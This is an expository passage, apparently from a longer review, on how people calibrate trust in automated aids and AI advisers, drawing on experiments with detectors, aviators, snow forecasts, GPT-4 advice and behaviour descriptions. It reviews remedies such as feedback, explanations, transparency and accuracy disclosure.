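The image-recognition experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* tracked trust in the same way, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants gave a first answer, saw the aid's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time.

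| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

An error by the aid lowered trust roughly three times as much as a correct recommendation raised it. The delta rule, like unbiased updating, produces this ratio when trust is at 75. With a learning rate of 0.06, trust would then fall by 4.5 points after an error and rise by 1.5 after a success, close to the averages in the table. Trust at the end of the experiment averaged 57, 74 and 82 for the three aids, so 75 is a reasonable value. At this learning rate, a person closes half of the gap between their trust and the aid's performance in about 11 trials.

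The delta rule does not explain why participants' final answers affected their trust. When participants had first answered correctly, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if they followed it and by 3.7 if they kept their own answer. The aid had made the same kind of error in both cases, so reliance itself affected what people concluded from the error. A correct recommendation also raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong (1.9 points against 1.2). This makes sense if trust partly reflects perceived utility, because an aid is useful only when it is right and the person would otherwise be wrong.

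### Errors that reliance hides

In the experiments with ships and images, people learned whether each trial had gone well or badly however carefully they had checked the aid. In ordinary work, people often discover an aid's error only by checking, and they check less when they think the aid is reliable. The number of errors they find is

outputs × error rate × share checked × share of checked errors caught.

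Suppose an aid makes 20 errors in 200 outputs. One person expects many errors, checks 80 percent of the outputs and catches 57 percent of the errors among them. This person finds 20 × 0.8 × 0.57 errors, or about nine. Another person expects few errors, checks 20 percent of the outputs and catches 11 percent of the errors among them. This person finds 20 × 0.2 × 0.11, or 0.44 of an error on average. (The catch rates are those of two people with a *d′* of 1.5 who expect 30 and 5 percent errors.)

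The person who expects few errors has about a 64 percent chance of finding none, in which case an aid that is wrong one time in ten appears to have a perfect record. On average, this person would need more than 450 outputs to find one error. A perfect record also seems to justify checking even less. If the share checked falls to 10 percent, the person will find an average of 0.22 errors in the next 200 outputs. Nobody in this example has misread or excused anything they noticed, so the person's view of the aid can become too favourable without the double counting that comes from ambiguous outcomes.

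The more suspicious person also gets an inaccurate picture. Besides catching nine real errors, they check 144 correct outputs and wrongly reject about 9 percent of them, or 13. They would count 22 errors in total, close to the true number of 20, so their estimate of the aid's reliability would be nearly right. But more than half of the outputs they counted as errors would be correct.

Feedback breaks this loop when it reaches people whether or not they checked. In the tractor simulation, a student who missed an obstacle saw the word "Collision" and lost an acre of crops. In the warehouse, participants lost points when a truck left too early or stayed too long. People therefore learned about errors they had missed, which may be one reason the effect of the descriptions weakened. By contrast, participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' gauge-monitoring experiments got little sign of the faults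 they had missed, so they had little reason to change their minds.

The feedback also has to make clear that the aid was at fault. If a factory learns that some faulty parts reached customers, but not which parts, its inspectors can blame the aid, each other or the supplier. Feedback may also reveal only one kind of error. When a screening program wrongly reports a tumour, further tests will usually show the mistake within weeks, but when it wrongly clears a patient, the hospital may not find out for years, or at all if the patient goes elsewhere. The staff would then learn much more about the program's false alarms than about its misses.

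Too low an opinion can also sustain itself. Someone who switches an aid off sees none of its later successes and keeps judging it by how it performed when they last used it. This matters most for machines that improve. A person who gave up on an AI assistant two years ago because it invented references remembers that version accurately, but the assistant may have improved since.

### Delegating to an AI assistant

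The experiment by Biswas and colleagues with grammar, travel and picture questions comes close to testing perceived utility directly. For each of 30 questions, participants rated their own confidence and the chance that the AI would be right, each from 0 to 100, then chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer.

Participants delegated more when they rated the AI higher and less when they were more confident in themselves. In an analysis that included both ratings, each 10-point increase in the AI's rating multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.21, and each 10-point increase in self-confidence multiplied them by about 0.86. The two effects are opposite in direction and similar in size, as we would expect if people compare the AI with themselves.

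However, people's choices only loosely followed their ratings of themselves and the AI. If they had always chosen whichever they rated higher, their choice would have flipped as soon as one rating passed the other. Instead, a 30-point increase in the AI's rating would raise the chance of delegating only from 50 percent to about 64 percent. The wording of the questions may explain part of this. Participants rated the AI's chance of answering the next question correctly, but for themselves they rated their confidence in their "ability to complete this task correctly". Someone who answers 70 to both questions does not necessarily think that they and the AI are equally likely to be right.

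Biswas and colleagues also tested whether beliefs changed as much as they should. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe about the AI if its next answer were right and if it were wrong. The replies show how firmly a person holds their opinion. For example, someone who starts at 70 percent and says they would go up to 80 after a right answer and down to 47 after a wrong one is giving their opinion the weight of two earlier outcomes. The researchers used these replies to calculate how far each later answer should have moved the person's belief. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as calculated.

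Such slow learning can keep people delegating to an AI that does worse than they would. The assistant got only three of the ten grammar questions right, so by the end the person in the example should have lowered their estimate from 70 percent to about 37 percent. If they lowered it only half as much, to about 53 percent, they would still prefer the AI if they thought their own chance of answering correctly was 50 percent.

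The slow learning among participants with the AI assistant may not conflict with the strong reactions to single errors among Hutchinson and colleagues' students, because the two studies used different standards. The students gave the latest outcome much more weight than older ones. The other participants changed their beliefs less than their own forecasts implied they should. When asked to imagine an error, they may have exaggerated how much it would affect them, in which case their forecasts were wrong and their later changes of belief may have been reasonable.

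Participants in this experiment saw the AI's answer and the correct one even when they had answered the question themselves, so they could learn about the AI without using it. But when they delegated a question, they did not find out whether they could have answered it. Someone who always delegates can therefore learn the AI's abilities very well and still make bad choices about when to delegate, because they can only guess at their own.

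### When trust does not predict use

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reported no detectable relationship between trust in automation and use of it. Seventeen US Army aviators did four five-minute trials in which they tracked a target, managed resources, communicated and monitored a system, all at the same time. They could hand any task to automation whenever they wanted, and they also received automatic prompts to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two.

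At the start, the aviators rated how ready they were to trust automation in general, and after each trial they rated their trust in this system. Those who trusted automation more in general also trusted this system more. But neither rating predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they switched it on themselves, or how often they accepted a prompt. The automation's reliability didn't affect how much they used it either.

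How often the aviators switched on the automation without a prompt varied by task. Each task came up 68 times, once per aviator per trial. The aviators switched it on unprompted 59 times for managing resources and 51 times for tracking, which both need constant attention, but only 25 times for communicating and 24 for monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier. Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires about trust are not enough to predict what aviators will do.

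With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation between general trust and use, since the correlation would have to be almost 0.5 to be statistically significant. The result also does not contradict the perceived utility account, because the aviators rated the automation but not their own ability to do without it. An aviator who thought the system mediocre might still have given it the tracking task, because doing that task by hand would have taken attention away from the other three tasks.

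The aviators' ratings were also broader than the decisions they were supposed to predict. The aviators gave one rating for automation in general and one for a whole trial with four different tasks. Their use of the automation varied greatly from task to task within a trial, which a single rating of trust could not have predicted. Biswas and colleagues instead asked about the AI's next answer to a particular kind of question, and participants then chose whether to use that answer.

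## What corrects a mistaken picture of a machine's reliability

A remedy for misplaced trust can raise or lower people's trust in all of a machine's answers. Raising it reduces disuse but increases misuse, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both, a remedy has to help people tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones.

Suppose an aid handles 100 cases. It gets 95 percent right of the 80 that are of a common kind and 40 percent right of the 20 that are of a rare kind, so it is right in 84 cases overall. Its user, working alone, would be right on 70 percent of either kind, and the user's errors are independent of the aid's. As before, misuse is the user's error rate on cases the aid gets wrong, and disuse is the user's error rate on cases the aid gets right.

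| What the user does | Correct answers in 100 | Misuse | Disuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every answer | 84 | 100% | 0% |
| Follows a random quarter of the answers | 73.5 | 48% | 23% |
| Follows the aid on the common kind only | 90 | 48% | 3% |

A general warning that the aid makes mistakes could make the user in the top row act like the one in the middle row, who avoids about half of the aid's errors but also rejects many of its correct answers. The user in the bottom row knows which answers to doubt, and so avoids just as many errors while rejecting hardly any correct answers. An overall change in trust can still be worthwhile. Someone who ignores this aid completely gets only 70 cases right, and would get 14 more right by following it blindly.

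### Feedback about outcomes

Feedback removes the ambiguity that lets people count an expectation as evidence. The believer and the sceptic described earlier double-counted 100 unclear slides and estimated the detector's reliability at 99 and 55 percent. If the experimenter had told them the right answer for each slide, and the detector had been right on 75, they would have estimated 78 and 72 percent.

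The feedback has to cover a fair sample of cases. In the earlier example of 200 slides, the detector did much better than the student overall but worse on the easy slides, the only ones the student could check without help. Given the right answers to 50 randomly chosen slides, the student would find about 14 errors of their own and five of the detector's. An organisation that can't check every output could therefore learn more from a small random sample than from all the cases somebody happened to query.

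In one of the 2002 experiments by Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, half of the students learned after 200 slides how many errors their aid had made. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reports that these students rated the aid's performance more favourably than the other students did, whether the aid was a machine or a person. The students who weren't given the total had evidently formed too low an opinion of the aid. But in the 2001 Army report, a better opinion did not always change students' choices.

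Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2007) distinguished appraisal errors, in which people misjudge whether they or the aid would do better, from intent errors, in which people disregard that comparison and choose on other grounds. A student who rejects the aid because they think it only fair to be paid for their own work makes an intent error, and telling them again how they and the aid performed won't help. The researchers therefore combined feedback with scenario training, which was meant to reduce intent errors. This cut disuse, the rejection of an aid that would do better, to 29 percent. In the Army report, 81 percent turned down a far superior aid, although the experiments differed in other ways too. Because disuse only covers aids that are better than the person, the 29 percent figure does not show whether people with this training would also have followed a worse one.

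Unlike a total, feedback after each case can show people which answers to doubt, if the errors follow a pattern they can see. But people then have to keep their own tally, and they don't always do this well. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), students read automated snow forecasts and decided whether a school should close, which it was supposed to do if at least six inches fell. After each decision, they learned how much snow had fallen and whether the forecast had pointed to the right choice. Each student saw 20 forecasts, which pointed to the right choice either 70 or 90 percent of the time.

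Students with the weaker forecasts later remembered an error rate of about 32 percent, close to the true 30. Those with the better forecasts remembered 16 percent in one experiment and 18 in another, when the true rate was 10. Remembering two errors in 20 as three would produce most of this overestimate, so it may reflect poor memory for small numbers as much as any special weight they gave to errors.

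The students' decisions varied less than their estimates. They followed the forecasts that were 90 percent accurate about 90 percent of the time, and those that were 70 percent accurate about 82 to 85 percent of the time. Anyone who can't tell which forecasts are wrong would do better to follow every one than to follow them only as often as they are right, which Short treats as the ideal. Departing at random from one in ten of the 90 percent forecasts lowers the share of correct decisions from 90 percent to 82 percent. Departures help only if more than half of them are from wrong forecasts. The students with the better forecasts decided less accurately than they would have by following every one.

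### Explanations of why the aid errs

Explaining why a machine makes errors changes how people interpret them. Someone who knows that a detector looks for contrast, and that good camouflage reduces it, can see a miss as a normal limitation rather than a sign that the machine is broken.

In the third of the 2003 studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, such an explanation raised both trust and reliance, whether the aid was better or worse than the student. It therefore reduced disuse of good aids but increased misuse of poor ones.

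Telling students that a detector can mistake a bush for a soldier doesn't help them judge how reliable it is, because a detector that makes 20 errors in 200 slides and one that makes 80 can both make that mistake. It might help with single verdicts, since students could be more suspicious when the detector reports a soldier in a slide full of bushes. But after a brief look at the photograph, few students would remember enough of it to do this reliably.

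Researchers in Germany had 47 people travel along a simulated motorway in a highly automated car while playing a game on a tablet. Before the drive, the researchers told about half of them that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and that the car would then stop safely at the roadside. These drivers also experienced such a stop during practice. The other drivers heard only that the car had a safe mode.

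For some drivers in each group, the car malfunctioned halfway through the journey. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale:

| Average trust | Before the malfunction | Just after | After further driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who knew the reasons (12) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Drivers who did not (11) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |

Only the drivers who were not given the explanation lost a statistically significant amount of trust, and they soon regained it. Hearing about the car's limits had not clearly lowered drivers' initial trust, which is reassuring for manufacturers who worry that disclosing limits will put customers off. But the groups were tiny, and a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other do not prove that the two falls differed. The informed drivers had also already experienced a harmless stop, which may have calmed them more than the explanation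 about reflections did.

The car announced the malfunction with a sound and a message and then pulled over, so the experiment shows how drivers react to a failure they can't overlook. It doesn't show whether drivers who knew about white trucks would watch the road more carefully near one, which is where the explanation could have helped them tell when to trust the car.

### Showing people the data behind the answer

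An aid can also display the data it used, so that people can check its reasoning. Human-factors researchers call this transparency, a term that also covers explanations and statements of confidence. Short cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which more transparency increased trust and dependence and reduced errors. But some of the studies in a 2022 review by Van de Merwe and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy, although none found a significant decline.

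In Short's experiments, each student saw two series of ten forecasts, one with raw data and one without. The raw data consisted of a map showing whether the wind would carry the storm to the school, and icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, which were red if they suggested heavy snow and black for light snow.

The two experiments differed in what the data showed when a forecast was wrong. In the experiment on noisy environments, which 202 students completed satisfactorily, the data still matched the forecast, as might happen when the weather itself is unpredictable. In the experiment on miscalculation, with 161 students, the data matched the snow that later fell, so a student who could read the icons could catch a wrong forecast in advance.

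| Effect of showing the raw data | Noisy environment | Miscalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust at the end of the series | No clear change | Higher |
| Following the forecast | No clear change | Less often |
| Correct decisions | Fewer | No clear change |

In the miscalculation experiment, seeing the raw data made students trust the forecaster more but follow it less. The two are compatible, because people may think well of a service for showing them the evidence that lets them overrule it. Measuring only trust would have suggested that the raw data made students rely on the forecasts more.

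The raw data may have had little to do with the loss of accuracy in the noisy-environment experiment. Students were least willing to follow forecasts close to the six-inch threshold, and the two series contained different forecasts. In the series without raw data, one of the two 90 percent forecasts of exactly six inches was wrong, so a student who overrode both would have made as many correct decisions as one who followed every forecast. In the series with raw data, both were right, and overriding them would have added two wrong decisions out of ten. The 70 percent forecasts also put the series with raw data at a disadvantage, though a smaller one.

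Accuracy did not fall in the miscalculation experiment, which used nearly identical methods. This hints that data that could reveal an error helped students somewhat. The direct comparison between the experiments also suggests this, but the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

The experiments offer little evidence on whether people forgive bad luck more readily than bad calculation. In the series without raw data, students in both experiments saw only forecasts and outcomes, with nothing to indicate why a forecast had failed. With raw data, students could see the cause only if they understood the icons, and several said the icons confused them. Nobody had told them how many inches the icons stood for. One heavy-snow icon, for example, meant two to four inches, and four meant eight to ten.

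Even so, about four in five students said only good things about the raw data, and more than half in each experiment thought the forecasts that came with it were more accurate, although both series were equally reliable. A display that people can't interpret can therefore raise their opinion of a machine without helping them use it.

### Stating how accurate the aid is

Telling people how accurate a machine is changes their expectations before they have seen any evidence. This counteracts disuse when people underrate the machine. In a 1995 study cited by Dzindolet and colleagues, Bliss and colleagues reduced the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore an alarm that has sounded falsely before, by publicising how trustworthy the alarm was. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found that a false figure changes expectations just as easily.

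Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested disclosure with AI advisers that were often wrong. Participants read five transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Participants earned money for identifying the honest contestant. After making their own guesses, they saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own or switch.

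The guesses came from GPT-4, which had been right on 56 percent of a larger set of 132 transcripts. The researchers chose which transcripts to show so that each participant's adviser was right 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. Only some participants learned their adviser's accuracy.

Participants who did not know that their adviser was right only 20 percent of the time relied on it too much and became significantly less accurate than they had been alone. Those who knew relied on it less and avoided this loss. An adviser that was right 40 percent of the time didn't improve anyone's accuracy, and participants relied on it less when they knew the figure. The 60 percent adviser improved accuracy, and participants relied on it about as much whether or not they knew the figure.

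The researchers also asked participants how well they expected the AI to do. Their expectations were too high for the two weaker advisers but about right for the best one, which explains why disclosure changed reliance only on the weaker ones. Disclosure therefore reduced misuse without causing disuse of the good adviser. But no adviser did much better than participants expected, so the experiment could not test whether disclosure also corrects disuse.

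Participants could have made even better use of the figure for the worst adviser. If an adviser picks the honest contestant only 20 percent of the time, one of the other two is honest 80 percent of the time. Guessing between those two would succeed 40 percent of the time, which is better than the 33 percent expected by chance. On average, participants only returned to the accuracy they had without advice, which was below chance for these transcripts. People seem to treat a low figure as a reason to ignore an adviser, even when its errors are informative.

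Participants did worse on the transcripts that GPT-4 had mostly got wrong, so some contestants probably misled both the participants and GPT-4. When errors overlap like this, telling people an AI's true overall accuracy still leaves them too confident in answers they and the AI agree on.

### Which figure to state

The same machine can have several true accuracy figures. Du and colleagues give the example of a bag scanner that sounds an alarm for 95 percent of threats and stays silent for 95 percent of harmless bags. If 100 of 10,000 bags contain a threat, the scanner catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless bags. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16 percent, are correct. When the scanner stays silent, the bag is harmless more than 99.9 percent of the time.

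A security officer who hears that the scanner is "95 percent accurate" will greatly overestimate the chance that there is a threat when the alarm sounds, and slightly underestimate the chance that there is no threat when it doesn't. The officer needs to know these two chances, which are called predictive values. Calculating them from the scanner's hit and correct-rejection rates requires knowing how common threats are and combining the figures correctly, which people find hard.

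Du and colleagues compared three ways of describing a detector's reliability to 60 university students. The students used a joystick to steady a swarm of simulated drones while looking for people in the drones' photographs. They could see only one task at a time, and each switch took half a second, so checking the photographs took time away from steadying the drones. An imperfect detector announced "Danger" when it found someone. Students received either its overall accuracy, its predictive values, or its hit and correct-rejection rates.

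People told the detector's overall accuracy or its predictive values relied on it more appropriately and scored higher than people told its hit and correct-rejection rates. Bagheri and Jamieson had earlier given operators a hit rate in a gauge-monitoring task like the one Parasuraman and colleagues used, and found no sign that it helped. Correct figures can therefore fail to help when people can't easily use them to make a decision.

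Unlike an overall figure, predictive values let people treat alarms and silence differently, but they don't help people tell one alarm from another. Du and colleagues suggest that an officer with the scanner would need to check only 16 of every 100 alarms if missing a threat were no worse than a wasted search, but the officer can't tell from the 16 percent figure which 16 to check.

A finer-grained display doesn't always help. Du and colleagues cite an experiment by Fletcher and colleagues in which people searched simulated sonar returns for targets while rings on the screen showed how likely each return was to be one. The rings did not improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise.

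### Separate expectations for separate cases

A total error count, a general explanation or an overall accuracy figure can lead people to follow a good aid and ignore a poor one, but it gives them no reason to doubt one answer more than another. People need to know where the aid fails if they are to do as well as the user who follows it only on the common kind of case.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested behaviour descriptions, which are short statements of how an AI performs on particular kinds of case. A description of a spam filter might be that it wrongly flags 53 percent of marketing emails. A user would then know which messages to check again, though not why the filter gets them wrong.

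The researchers recruited 225 American online workers to detect fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. A third of them worked alone. The others had an AI that the researchers described as 90 percent accurate. Each person labelled 20 items from the whole set and ten from two kinds on which the AI did much worse than usual. Half of the people with an AI also saw, beside each of those ten items, how accurate the AI was on that kind.

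Cabrera and colleagues found that the descriptions could improve accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's failures on items with descriptions, which reduced misuse. They also tended to rely on the AI more for items without descriptions, where it was more accurate, which reduced disuse. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not change significantly. Among the remedies with direct experimental evidence, the use of descriptions comes closest to helping people tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong without raising or lowering their trust overall.

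The greater reliance on the other items makes sense. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time overall but only 40 percent of the time on one-tenth of the items, it must be right nearly 96 percent of the time on the rest. Someone who learns about the weak tenth should therefore trust the AI more on the other items, even though they have learned only about a weakness.

However, the comparison may overstate how much the descriptions helped. A third of the items came from the AI's weak areas, so its accuracy on the 30 items was probably well below the 90 percent people had heard. If it was right on 90 percent of the general items and 40 percent of those from its weak areas, it would have been right on only 73 percent overall. In that case, people without descriptions had a misleading figure, and the descriptions may have helped partly by correcting it.

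The benefits also varied. A description adds little when people can already see that the AI is wrong, and knowing that it is probably wrong doesn't help someone who can't identify the bird. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting the AI's wrong answer leaves the correct one, but with many species, the person still has to find the right one.

People's greater reliance on the AI for items without descriptions could also become a weakness. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions few and simple, because people start to ignore warnings that appear constantly. But people may then take the absence of a warning as a sign that the AI is reliable. If the developers have overlooked one of its weak areas, people will be less likely to catch errors there than if they had seen no descriptions at all.

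Descriptions of a machine's weaknesses can go out of date. An update may remove a known weakness and introduce another, so that a user who follows the old description doubts good answers and accepts bad ones. Cabrera and colleagues propose rerunning the tests after each update and giving users the new results.
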